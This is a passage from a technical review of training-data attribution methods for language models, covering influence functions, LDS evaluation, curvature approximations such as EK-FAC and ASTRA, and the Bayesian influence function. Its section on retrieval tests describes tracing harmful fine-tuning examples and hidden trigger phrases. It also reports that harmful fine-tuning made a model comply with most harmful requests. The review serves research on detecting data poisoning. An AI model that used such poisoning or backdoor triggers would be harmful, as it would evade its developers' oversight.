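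When even 100 runs are too many, researchers can use the tail-patch score, which needs less compute. They briefly train a finished model on the examples that an estimate ranks highest for a query, then measure how much more probable the query's text becomes. *LoRIF* (2026) compares this score with the LDS for small GPT-2 models trained from scratch, using 100 random halves of the training data and five models for each half. The two scores ranked most attribution methods similarly, except one based on similar internal representations. The tail-patch score tests only the examples ranked most helpful, so it gives no information about data that harms the query.

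### What to count as a query's loss

For a single query, summing and averaging the loss over tokens give the same correlations, because the query's length is fixed. The choice matters when combining errors from several queries, since the longest texts would dominate a sum. Kreer and colleagues averaged the NLL over each sequence in their fine-tuning test, but a sum would have given the same ranking because they had cut all the texts into sequences of 1,024 tokens.

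Length matters more for training examples. Many training programs average the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so an example with 1,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one with 100. The influence score must then use the example's summed NLL, because using the mean per token would give short examples too much weight in the prediction.

An average over a long query can also hide the effect of interest. Suppose fine-tuning teaches the model a date, which lowers the NLL of five tokens by 1 each and leaves the other 995 unchanged. The query's average falls by only 0.005, and a slight change in how well the model predicts punctuation could outweigh this. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a similar problem on the training side. They fine-tuned language models on invented facts and traced what the models had learned back to the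 training documents. The evidence was usually in a small part of a document, and averaging the scores over the whole document obscured the signal with noise.

If the query consists of a question and an answer, it often makes sense to measure the loss only on the answer. Fine-tuning on exam questions may make the wording of other exam questions more predictable without improving the answers, and the NLL of the whole text would mix changes in the two. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* measures only the answer loss for mathematics problems, and Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues do the same for arithmetic. The influence score must use the gradient of the same loss, over the same tokens.

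In the original LDS tests, Park and colleagues measured the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of NLL, because this let them treat classification as logistic regression. For a model that gives a single label, the log-odds rise whenever the NLL falls, so the two measures rank individual models in exactly opposite orders. After averaging over seeds or over the tokens of a text, the orders may no longer be exactly opposite. For their language experiment, they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether a sentence answers a question. They removed one of the model's final operations to stop its outputs from levelling off, and this raised the LDS. A score from such a test may not carry over to the NLL of ordinary text.

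### Keeping the queries separate from the training data

A query that nearly repeats a training example is not held out. It also makes the prediction too easy, because a simple search for shared words would find the example with the largest effect.

The first precaution is to divide the texts into training examples and queries before cutting them into sequences, since otherwise parts of one article can end up in both sets. The next is to search for long runs of words that appear in both sets, and then to compare numerical representations of the texts to catch paraphrases and translations. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues searched their web text for the held-out problems and for the format of their arithmetic data, and found no matches. They also excluded one type of problem from training. The models saw multiplication followed by addition, but all 200 test problems required addition followed by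 multiplication. They also tested models trained without arithmetic, which solved none of the 200.

Pretraining data can contain the queries too. This matters less for comparing subsets, since all the runs start from the same checkpoint, but fine-tuning can't lower the loss much on a text the model has already memorized. Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by using made-up facts.

If the same fact appears in ten fine-tuning examples, removing one may change almost nothing, while removing all ten has a large effect. Yu and colleagues found that such redundancy consistently made attribution worse. Deleting the repeats would make the test cleaner but less like real fine-tuning, so it is better to leave them in and report how many there are.

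### The linear datamodeling score

To define the LDS exactly, write F_q(S) for the measured loss of query q after training on subset S, averaged over seeds if there are several, and G_q(S) for the prediction. With M subsets and Q queries,

LDS = (1/Q) · Σ_q ρ( [G_q(S₁), …, G_q(S_M)], [F_q(S₁), …, F_q(S_M)] )

where ρ is the Spearman correlation. The calculation takes one query at a time, correlates its M predictions with its M measured losses, and then averages the results over the queries. Some papers vary this slightly. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, for instance, report the median over queries for their larger model.

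The more familiar Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. It is the covariance of the two lists of numbers divided by the product of their standard deviations, and runs from −1 to 1. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, as the documentation of climpred, a package for checking climate forecasts, defines it. If there are no ties and d is the difference between a subset's two ranks, it simplifies to

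ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / (M · (M² − 1))

Suppose the predicted changes in loss for four subsets are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and the measured changes are 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30. The order is the same, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is only 0.81 because the last point is far from the line through the other three. Spearman is therefore less sensitive to a single unusual run, but it does not penalize predictions for missing the size of an unusually large effect.

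It is sensible to report both Pearson and Spearman correlations, as *Bergson* does. Pearson is also easier to correct for seed noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives its corrections for Pearson and converts the result to Spearman by assuming that predictions and losses are jointly normal. Under that assumption, the two correlations are nearly equal. For example, a Pearson correlation of 0.50 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.48.

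Under the convention used here, a good estimate has a positive LDS. A program that gives helpful examples positive scores will produce a negative LDS unless it also reverses the sign of the loss, which dattri does automatically.

### Correlating across subsets or across queries

In an appendix, Kreer and colleagues write the LDS differently. Their equation 19 takes one subset at a time, correlates predictions and losses across the queries, and then averages over the subsets. This is a different quantity, and it can even have the opposite sign. Take three queries and four subsets:

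| Query | Measured loss in subsets 1 to 4 | Predicted change in subsets 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 |
| B | 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 |
| C | 3.00, 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 |

Along each row, the measured loss and the prediction rise together, so every query has a correlation of +1 across subsets and the LDS is +1. But the correlation across queries is −1 in all four subsets. In subset 1, for example, the measured losses down the column are 1.00, 2.00 and 3.00, while the predictions are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01.

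All twelve predicted changes would still be exactly right if the losses after fine-tuning on the full dataset were 0.97 for A, 1.98 for B and 2.99 for C. The correlation is −1 because raw losses differ between queries mainly in how hard the texts are to predict, which has little to do with the choice of subset.

The distortion can also make an estimate look better than it is. Adding each query's reference loss to its predicted change turns the predictions for subset 1 into 1.00, 2.00 and 3.00, and the correlation across queries becomes +1. But an estimate that predicts no change would give 0.97, 1.98 and 2.99, and also score +1.

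Park and colleagues originally defined the LDS for a single query, across subsets, and then averaged it over the test set. *LDS snippets* (2023), code that their coauthor Georgiev published for image-generating models, does the same. It averages the models trained on each subset and then computes one Spearman correlation per query. The dattri library and Ilyas and Engstrom also correlate across subsets. Equation 19 is in an appendix and may not match the code behind the published scores, so it doesn't prove that Kreer and colleagues calculated their LDS scores in the unusual direction. Anyone who wants to compare new results with theirs should first check which direction they used.

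A correlation across queries is also useful, because it can show how well influence functions predict which held-out texts a given dataset will help or harm most. The measured values must be changes in loss instead of raw losses. In the example, subtracting the reference losses changes the correlation from −1 to +1. The prediction must also be the full predicted change, because the constant that separates a sum over kept examples from a sum over left-out examples varies between queries. The result should have its own name, since it is not an LDS.

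### Errors of size and common shifts

A perfect rank correlation is compatible with predictions that are badly wrong in size. Two further measures reveal this. One is the slope from a regression of the measured changes on the predicted changes, fitted with an intercept. A slope of 1 means that differences between subsets have the right size, and a slope of 0.1 means that the predicted differences are ten times too large. The other measure compares the squared error with that of predicting no change:

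relative error = Σ (measured − predicted)² / Σ (measured)²

A value of 0 is perfect, and anything above 1 is worse than predicting no change. Suppose the measured changes for one query are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04:

| Predicted changes | Spearman | Slope | Intercept | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 81 |
| 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.81 |
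| 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 13.3 |

Relative error alone can make a large underestimate look acceptable, because predictions that are ten times too small still have lower error than predicting no change. The slope shows that the predictions are too small.

Errors of this size do occur. Ilyas and Engstrom compared their method with Park and colleagues' TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection, and with EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature matrix layer by layer so that its inverse is feasible to compute for large models. Both methods' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude, and the researchers had to rescale them to show them on the same plot as the measured losses. This may not matter for choosing between datasets, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether a planned fine-tuning run will raise the loss on medical text by 0.01 or by 0.1.

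The last row of the table shows a shift shared by all runs. Suppose every fine-tuning run raises the loss on every query by 0.1, perhaps because the new data has an unusual format. Even if the estimate misses this shift, the LDS doesn't change, because every measurement rises by the same amount. Subtracting the loss of the model fine-tuned on all of D would also hide the shift, because that model's loss includes it. If the pretrained model's loss is subtracted instead, the shift appears as an intercept.

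A shift that all queries share but that differs between subsets has the opposite effect and can produce a high LDS by itself. For example, subsets with more corrupted text may raise the loss on every query. An estimate that detects only the corrupted text would then do well on all the queries without distinguishing between them. One can check for this by subtracting each subset's average over the queries from both the measured and the predicted changes and recomputing the LDS.

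The predictions belong on the horizontal axis, because random error in the measured losses then makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it. Random error in the predictions still pulls the slope towards zero. Fitting one slope to many queries also requires subtracting each query's average from both its predicted and measured values. In the three-query example, a single line through all twelve raw points has a slope of −34, but after the subtraction the slope is 1.

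### Baselines that an estimate should beat

An LDS of 0.2 means little without knowing what simpler methods achieve on the same retrained models.

GradSim ignores curvature, so comparing other methods with it shows whether the extra computation for curvature improves the prediction. Its accuracy varies greatly between settings. In the from-scratch experiments by Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, GradSim computed from a single checkpoint had almost no correlation with retraining. But in the fine-tuning test by Kreer and colleagues, it came close to EK-FAC and beat the BIF. Since GradSim has no natural scale for predicting the effect of removing data, researchers should fit a multiplier on separate subsets before calculating its relative error. They should also use separate subsets to tune any other setting, such as damping.

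Text similarity requires no gradients. One can score each training example by the words it shares with the query, or by how similar the model's internal representations of the two texts are, and predict that leaving out similar examples raises the loss. Park and colleagues included a representation-based version in their LDS tests, which covered fine-tuned BERT and image networks trained from scratch, and found that it could not make meaningful predictions.

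Text similarity does better at a different task, finding the source of a fact. Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter language model, on sentences with known facts. A standard word-matching search found the sentences labelled as the sources more often than TRAK did, but removing the examples TRAK picked and retraining reduced accuracy on those facts more than removing the labelled sources did. Retrieval accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for a retraining experiment.

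The third baseline is the average effect of any fine-tuning. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* shows why it is needed. When the researchers fine-tuned Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, on single sentences, some other sentences became more probable regardless of the training sentence, and some training sentences affected all the others about equally. The baseline averages each query's change over one group of subsets and uses that average as the prediction for the remaining subsets. Because the prediction is the same for every subset, its LDS is undefined. But it can have a low relative error and a high correlation across queries, and an estimate meant to predict the total change from fine-tuning should beat it on both.

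Park and colleagues describe a way to estimate how well any sum of individual scores could do: fit the scores directly to retraining results by regression, then test them on new subsets. This takes a lot of compute. For one set of image networks trained from scratch, they used the results of up to 300,000 models. The benchmark also applies only to additive predictions. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two models of the data can have identical individual scores and still differ in how examples act together, and the LDS of those scores cannot distinguish them.

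## Estimating influence from gradients and curvature

The hard part of computing the influence score −∇qᵀH⁻¹∇m is inverting the enormous matrix H, since the two gradients are easy to compute. Estimators differ mainly in what they use in place of H⁻¹. Those that need the least compute leave it out, and the most exact solve for it iteratively.

### How the inverse changes a ranking

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the training loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1), training example A's is (10, 1), and training example B's is (2, 3).

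Gradient similarity (GradSim) takes the inner product and reverses its sign, giving −11 for A and −5 for B, so A looks more than twice as helpful. The inverse Hessian divides each parameter's contribution by its curvature. A then scores −(10/100 + 1/1) = −1.10 and B scores −(2/100 + 3/1) = −3.02, so B is the more helpful example. Most of A's inner product comes from the first parameter, which the rest of the training data tightly constrains.

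Damping adds a constant λ to each curvature before the division:

| Estimate | Score of A | Score of B | More helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim | −11 | −5 | A |
| Full inverse, λ = 0 | −1.10 | −3.02 | B |
| Damped inverse, λ = 1 | −0.60 | −1.52 | B |
| Damped inverse, λ = 100 | −0.060 | −0.040 | A |

The order switches at λ = 32. Damping moves the estimate from the full inverse towards GradSim, so two researchers who use the same method with different damping can get different rankings.

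### Gradient similarity

score = −∇qᵀ∇m

GradSim's only setting is the checkpoint. A variant called TracIn sums the products over several saved checkpoints, weighting each product by the learning rate at that checkpoint.

Ignoring curvature is less crude than it sounds when training is short. Suppose plain gradient descent runs for K steps with learning rate η, and a training example exerts a constant push of size 1 in a direction with curvature σ. The parameters move by about

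(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

If ηKσ is small, this is close to ηK regardless of curvature, so GradSim multiplied by ηK is nearly right. Curvature matters only in directions where the run is long enough for the parameters to settle. This may explain why GradSim often does well in fine-tuning. Sindlinger and colleagues note that it often matched EK-FAC in earlier fine-tuning experiments by Jaburi and colleagues. It also came close to EK-FAC on the fine-tuned Pythia-14M.

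### Random projection: TRAK and TrackStar

A gradient for a model with 100 million parameters takes up about 400 megabytes, so storing one for each of a million training examples would take 400 terabytes. Random projection multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that shortens it to k numbers while roughly preserving inner products. With k = 4,096, the million gradients fit in 16 gigabytes, and the curvature matrix has only k rows and columns.

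TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, treats the trained network as a logistic regression on its own projected gradients. Write φ for the projected gradient of an example's log-odds, Φ for the table with one such row per training example, and p_m for the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on training example m. Up to a constant factor, and with the sign used here,

score = −φ_qᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_m · (1 − p_m)

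The last factor gives little weight to examples the model already predicts confidently. TRAK usually averages its scores over several trained models. Its projection loses some gradient information, and it simplifies the curvature by weighting all training examples equally in ΦᵀΦ.

A larger k isn't always better. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried values from 128 to 20,480 for an image network with 3,072 training examples, and 512 worked best. When k exceeds the number of training examples, ΦᵀΦ has no inverse.

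TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues designed for pretraining data, uses projected gradients ĝ of the loss itself:

score = −cos(C^(−1/2) ĝ_q, C^(−1/2) ĝ_m), with C = α · C_query + (1 − α) · C_train

Each C is an average of ĝĝᵀ over either the queries or the training examples. Mixing the two averages suppresses directions that all the queries share, such as those reflecting their common format. C is only a loose substitute for curvature because these averages use the gradients for the real next tokens.

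TrackStar's cosine score is a problem for predicting loss because it ignores the length of the training gradient. If two training gradients point the same way but one is 100 times longer, the longer one should have 100 times the effect on the query, yet both get the same score. The sum of these scores over a subset of the data therefore has no clear meaning. TrackStar is better suited to finding related texts, and researchers who use it to predict held-out loss should at least restore the length of the training gradient.

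### The damped Gauss-Newton matrix

The Hessian of a network's training loss splits into two parts:

H = G + R, with G = (1/n) · Σ JᵢᵀLᵢJᵢ

Jᵢ contains the rates at which the network's outputs on example i change with its parameters, and Lᵢ is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. The remainder R contains the curvature of the network itself, multiplied by its remaining prediction errors. Dropping R leaves a matrix without negative curvature, so any positive damping makes it invertible:

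score = −∇qᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇m

R is zero if the outputs depend linearly on the parameters, and small if the model predicts its training data almost perfectly. Neither condition is likely to hold at the start of fine-tuning, so dropping R reduces the accuracy of a forecast more than that of a reconstruction.

For large models, G is also too big to store. But a program can multiply G by a vector without writing the matrix down, and can therefore search for v = (G + λI)⁻¹∇q in small steps of size α:

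v ← v − α · [(G + λI)v − ∇q]

The bracket is zero when v is correct. LiSSA, the solver Koh and Liang used, works like this with random batches of data and can take thousands of steps. The step size must stay below about 1 divided by the largest curvature. In the two-parameter example that limit is about 0.01, so the error along the flatter direction shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its initial size. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after J steps has roughly the same effect as extra damping of 1/(αJ). With a step size α of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the extra damping is 0.1.

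A value for λ can be estimated from the learning rate η and the number of training steps K. In a nearly flat direction, the damped inverse multiplies the gradient by about 1/λ, while K steps of training move the parameters by about ηK times the gradient. Setting λ = 1/(ηK) makes these factors equal. For example, a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps give λ = 0.1. Wang and colleagues used a refined version of this rule, with values from about 0.001 to 0.1. The simple rule is for plain gradient descent, but fine-tuning usually uses Adam, which rescales every parameter's steps, so it is safer to try several values on separate subsets.

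### EK-FAC, step by step

EK-FAC stands for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. If a layer's weight matrix W turns an input vector a into an output s = Wa, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to s, then the gradient with respect to W is gaᵀ, a matrix containing the product of every entry of g with every entry of a.

1. Keep one block of the curvature matrix per layer and set everything between layers to zero. The block for W is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ over the training tokens. The Kronecker product ⊗ replaces each entry of the left matrix with that entry times the whole right matrix. In this step, g comes from tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, because for NLL the average then equals the Gauss-Newton block.
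2. Average the two factors separately. With A as the average of aaᵀ and S as the average of ggᵀ, approximate the block by A ⊗ S. This would be exact if inputs and gradients were independent.
3. Decompose A into Q_A D_A Q_Aᵀ and S into Q_S D_S Q_Sᵀ. The columns of Q are eigenvectors, which are directions, and the entries of D are eigenvalues, which here measure curvature. Multiplying each eigenvalue of A by each eigenvalue of S gives the eigenvalues of A ⊗ S. The older method K-FAC uses these products.
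4. Correct the eigenvalues. Rotate each gradient to Q_Sᵀ(gaᵀ)Q_A, and let Λ be the table of its average squared entries.
5. Apply the inverse. Rotate the query's gradient V for this layer in the same way, divide each entry by the matching entry of Λ + λ, and rotate the result back:

   Q_S [ (Q_SᵀVQ_A) / (Λ + λ) ] Q_Aᵀ

6. Take the inner product with each training example's gradient, add up the layers and reverse the sign.

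The correction in step 4 matters when inputs and gradients are large on the same tokens. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, with a = g = 2 on half the tokens and a = g = 0 on the rest. The averages of a² and g² are both 2, so K-FAC uses their product, 4, as the curvature. EK-FAC uses the true average of a²g², which is 8. EK-FAC cannot correct the directions, which still come from A and S.

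For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while A, S and Λ have a million each.

### Which layers EK-FAC leaves out

Grosse and colleagues included only the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Wang and colleagues did the same for GPT-2. Sindlinger and colleagues included every linear layer except the token embeddings and the final layer that scores candidate tokens. With 50,000 candidates, the gradient covariance S for that final layer would have 2.5 billion entries.

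Omitting a layer amounts to assuming that it stays fixed. If fine-tuning changes all the parameters, the estimate misses any change in loss that comes from the omitted layers. Freezing those layers during fine-tuning makes the comparison fair, but the result then applies only to fine-tuning with those layers frozen.

Many developers fine-tune only low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze W and train two thin matrices U and V, so the layer computes (W + UV)a. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and adapters of rank 8, they train 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. EK-FAC can treat U and V as two separate layers. The stored gradients are 256 times smaller, but V still needs a 4,096 × 4,096 input covariance, and U needs a gradient covariance of the same size.

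LoRA complicates forecasts. Training normally starts with U at zero, so that the adapters do not change the model at first. While U is zero, changing V has no effect, so the gradient for V is zero. A score computed then reflects only U, and it depends on the random starting values of V. The joint effect of changing both matrices is in the remainder R, which the Gauss-Newton matrix drops. Computing the scores after a short warm-up run avoids the zero gradient, but the forecast then relies on a little training having already happened.

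### ASTRA

ASTRA, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, combines EK-FAC with the iterative solver:

v ← v − α · (P + λ̃I)⁻¹ [(G̃ + λI)v − ∇q]

P is the EK-FAC matrix, λ̃ is its damping, and G̃ is the Gauss-Newton matrix on a random batch. The score is −vᵀ∇m. Dividing by the EK-FAC curvature lets steep and flat directions converge at similar speeds. Starting from v = 0 with α = 1 and λ̃ = λ, the first step gives the EK-FAC estimate. Further steps remove the errors caused by separating layers and factors. ASTRA still drops R and uses a single checkpoint.

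The table lists the cost of each method beyond computing one gradient per training example.

| Estimate | Additional computation | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|
| GradSim | None | Checkpoint |
| TRAK | One k × k inverse per model, usually for several models | k, number of models |
| TrackStar | One pass over the training gradients | k, mixing weight α |
| Damped Gauss-Newton by LiSSA | Up to thousands of steps per query | λ, step size, number of steps |
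| EK-FAC | Two passes over the training data, two decompositions per layer | λ, layers |
| ASTRA | EK-FAC plus 200 to 300 steps per query | λ, λ̃, layers, step size, batch size, number of steps |

### Tests against retraining

EK-FAC made influence functions possible for large language models. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply them to pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application of influence functions was to image models with 300 million parameters. They found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster, but they measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response function instead of retraining.

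Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested how well influence scores predict the results of retraining, using networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained classifiers of handwritten digits from scratch and computed the scores after training. For each setting, they retrained on 100 random halves of the data, with 50 seeds each. More accurate curvature estimates consistently gave a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS). The table shows how much each simplification between the exact Hessian and K-FAC contributed to the total drop in LDS, for an eight-layer network at three points in training.

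| Simplification | 10 passes over the data | 100 passes | 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop R | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Separate the layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Use EK-FAC within each layer | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Use K-FAC's eigenvalues | 18% | 24% | 39% |

These are shares of a total that shrinks as training converges. In Hong and colleagues' tables, K-FAC's eigenvalues account for 18% to 46% of the fall in LDS, although the paper attributes most of the lost accuracy to them. The eigenvalues usually account for the largest share of the error in the matrix, but a step's share of that error can differ greatly from its share of the fall in LDS. Early in training, dropping R caused 4% of the matrix error and 72% of the fall in LDS. ASTRA also drops R, so if language models behave similarly, it would not fix the main weakness of a forecast.

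Wang and colleagues ran the most relevant test for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for three passes over 4,656 sequences of Wikipedia text, then repeated this on 100 random halves of the data, ten times each. They measured the loss on 100 query sequences and computed the influence scores after training. They also tested small regression and image networks trained from scratch. ASTRA beat EK-FAC in almost all settings. Its LDS was around 0.5 in many of them, and averaging the influence scores over several trained models often raised it to 0.6.

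The largest gain was for an image network, where averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6 against 0.25 for EK-FAC. This gain probably overstates the benefit for language models, because EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolution layers, which GPT-2 does not have.

In two image experiments, Wang and colleagues also removed the flatter directions from the estimate, and the LDS fell. Heavy damping and stopping the solver early suppress these directions most. LiSSA can therefore perform poorly because it ran for too few steps, rather than because of a fault in influence functions.

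### Tests of retrieval

Other studies test whether high-scoring examples resemble the query in some expected way. Li and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 and Mistral, two language models with about 7 billion parameters. They computed scores during and after fine-tuning, using GradSim, LiSSA and DataInf, a fast approximation designed for LoRA. They didn't test EK-FAC. For comparison, they also ranked training examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to its representations of the query.

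In one task, the fine-tuning data contained 20 harmful examples, and a method succeeded if the example it ranked highest for a harmful response was one of them. With 20 benign examples mixed in, LiSSA succeeded 95% of the time on Llama 2. With 230 benign examples, LiSSA succeeded 0.3% of the time, DataInf 7.3% and representation similarity 97.7%. Picking at random would succeed 8% of the time, so LiSSA did far worse than chance, which suggests a systematic problem. For instance, a few benign examples with very long gradients could top every ranking. Dividing by gradient length would be a simple way to check this.

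Representation similarity also did best at finding training examples of the same emotion or grammatical exercise, and at finding examples with the same hidden trigger phrase. On arithmetic problems, all the methods found the right category at least 94% of the time.

These tests assume that examples in the same category have the largest effect, but Park and colleagues' experiment with mT5 showed that this need not be true. Li and colleagues also ran one retraining test, in which they fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected. On the emotion and grammar tasks, the examples chosen by representation similarity gave higher accuracy. This is useful evidence about data selection, but they measured accuracy, not held-out loss, and did not test whether the scores predicted the size of any change.

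Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more careful retrieval test in November 2026. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without all the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which gave them good reason to think the removed sentences mattered. They then computed influence scores after training and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set. To isolate the pattern, they ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on an incorrect counterpart.

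For the largest model, up to 86% of the top ten results contained the right pattern for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". A standard word-matching search scored 100% on the reflexives. For facts, the best score was 35%. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest.

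Many of the apparent failures were still related to the query. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But Sindlinger and colleagues converted all three estimates to cosines, which they blame for some poor matches on facts. In the Wikipedia model, 22% of K-FAC's top-ten matches were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place name and a date.

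They also found that sentence rankings depend on the implementation. Versions of K-FAC and EK-FAC that compressed the gradients ranked sentences almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.90. These versions correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with one that kept full training gradients and simplified the query gradients instead, though this check used just 16 query pairs per pattern. A published comparison should therefore state how it compressed the gradients, since the name "EK-FAC" is not enough to reproduce the scores.

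| Study | Training | What the test measures | Held-out loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Pretrained language models | Agreement with the proximal Bregman response function | No |
| Li and colleagues | 7B language models fine-tuned with LoRA | Retrieval, and accuracy after training on selected examples | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Digit classifiers from scratch | LDS on images | Not for text |
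| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 fine-tuned; small networks from scratch | LDS | Yes, for GPT-2 |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | GPT-2-type models from scratch | Retrieval | No |

None of these studies tested scores computed before fine-tuning against its measured effect.

### Do the three causes of failure hold up?

Li and colleagues gave three reasons for the poor results on large language models: unavoidable errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence, and a mismatch between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour.

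Later work confirms that approximation errors matter but does not show that they are unavoidable. Hong et al. and Wang et al. both improved their predictions by computing the curvature more accurately, although neither group tested a model near the size of Llama 2.

Li and colleagues' explanation for the errors is also doubtful. They argue that the Hessian of a fine-tuned model has curvature in few directions, so its damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and influence functions reduce to GradSim. They illustrate this with simulated matrices. The argument is correct for the directions without curvature, but these are irrelevant if one uses the Gauss-Newton matrix G, because with NLL as the loss, every training gradient lies entirely within the directions in which G has curvature. Whether influence functions reduce to GradSim then depends on how large λ is compared with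 the curvature in those directions, as in the two-parameter example.

The scores of LiSSA and GradSim were almost identical in these tests. On Mistral, both identified harmful examples 82.5%, 35.0% and 21.2% of the time as the number of benign examples grew. But LiSSA usually starts from the query gradient, which gives the GradSim ranking, so stopping it before it converges would produce the same pattern, as would heavy damping. Running LiSSA for longer, or with less damping, would help separate these explanations.

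The concern about convergence is better supported. Li and colleagues found that the accuracy of GradSim and DataInf fluctuated between checkpoints of the same fine-tuning run, while representation similarity remained accurate. In Hong and colleagues' digit classifiers, the LDS rose during training and then levelled off. This fits Bae and colleagues' earlier finding that unfinished training is a large source of error. Still, Wang and colleagues report that influence functions with accurate curvature have strong predictive power even where the assumptions may not hold, so incomplete convergence seems to limit the method but not make it useless.

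The argument about parameters and behaviour is the weakest, because an influence score depends on the direction in which the parameters move as well as the distance. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on benign data and on harmful data, and concluded that parameter changes may not reliably capture changes in behaviour. The parameters moved the same distance, 0.13, in both cases, but the share of harmful requests that the model complied with changed by 0.24 percentage points in one case and 90.71 in the other. An influence score multiplies the movement by the query's gradient. If that gradient is (1, 0), a movement of (0.13, 0) raises the loss by about 0.13, while an equally long movement of (0, 0.13) leaves it almost unchanged.

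## Estimating influence by sampling nearby parameters

The Bayesian influence function (BIF) estimates influence without the Hessian, by making many small random changes to a checkpoint's parameters and measuring the loss on both the training example and the query after each change. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the model depends on the same parameters for both texts, so more training on one should also lower the loss on the other.

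Suppose the training example has losses of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 under three random parameter changes, and the query has losses of 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. The covariance of the two lists is 0.02. The BIF is minus the covariance, or −0.02, so the training example helps.

### From a weight to a covariance

The classical derivation follows a single best set of parameters. The Bayesian one uses a probability distribution that favours parameters with a low training loss. Give one training example the weight w and every other example the weight 1. With φ(θ) as the prior distribution, the probability of θ is proportional to

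F(θ) = φ(θ) · exp(−w · m(θ) − sum of the other training losses)

and the average loss on the query is

E[q] = ∫ q(θ) F(θ) dθ / ∫ F(θ) dθ

When w increases, F changes at the rate −m · F. Dividing by ∫ F dθ, the numerator changes at the rate −E[q · m] and the denominator at the rate −E[m]. The quotient rule then gives

dE[q]/dw = −E[q · m] + E[q] · E[m] = −Cov(m, q)

Kreer and colleagues define the BIF as this derivative. The definition doesn't require a unique minimum or an invertible Hessian. Because the losses are summed rather than averaged, the predicted effect of removing an example is +Cov(m, q), and multiplying the BIF by n puts it on the scale of the earlier influence scores.

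The BIF is still a derivative, so it still has the error that comes from treating a finite change in the data as infinitesimal. In the earlier example with the data 1, 2, 3 and 6, the classical formula predicts that removing the 6 has no effect on the loss at a held-out point of 3. The BIF with a flat prior predicts that the average loss rises by 0.03, but it actually rises by 0.54. The higher-order interactions that Kreer and colleagues say the BIF captures are interactions among parameters, not the effects of large changes to the dataset.

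### The local posterior

Sampling from the full posterior of a large neural network is infeasible, and a developer usually wants to know about one particular checkpoint θ*. Kreer and colleagues therefore use a local posterior, which favours both low training loss and closeness to θ*:

p(θ) ∝ exp( −β · Σ ℓ_k(θ) − (γ/2) · ‖θ − θ*‖² )

The sum runs over the losses ℓ_k of the n training examples. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the training data shape the distribution, and the localization strength γ sets how strongly θ is held near the checkpoint. If β is not 1, the derivative with respect to an example's weight is −β · Cov(m, q). The factor β doesn't affect rankings, but a prediction of the size of a change must include it.

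This definition works at any checkpoint, so we can compute the BIF before fine-tuning to make a forecast. However, the fine-tuning loss has a slope at the pretrained checkpoint, which shifts the centre of the distribution towards lower loss. For example, with one parameter, a total slope of 6, a total curvature of 10, γ = 2 and β = 1, the centre lies 6/12 = 0.5 away from θ*. The forecast therefore describes a model already partly fine-tuned on the whole dataset. Estimating the effect of introducing a new text instead requires leaving that text out of the sum and only recording its loss.

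### From checkpoint to influence matrix

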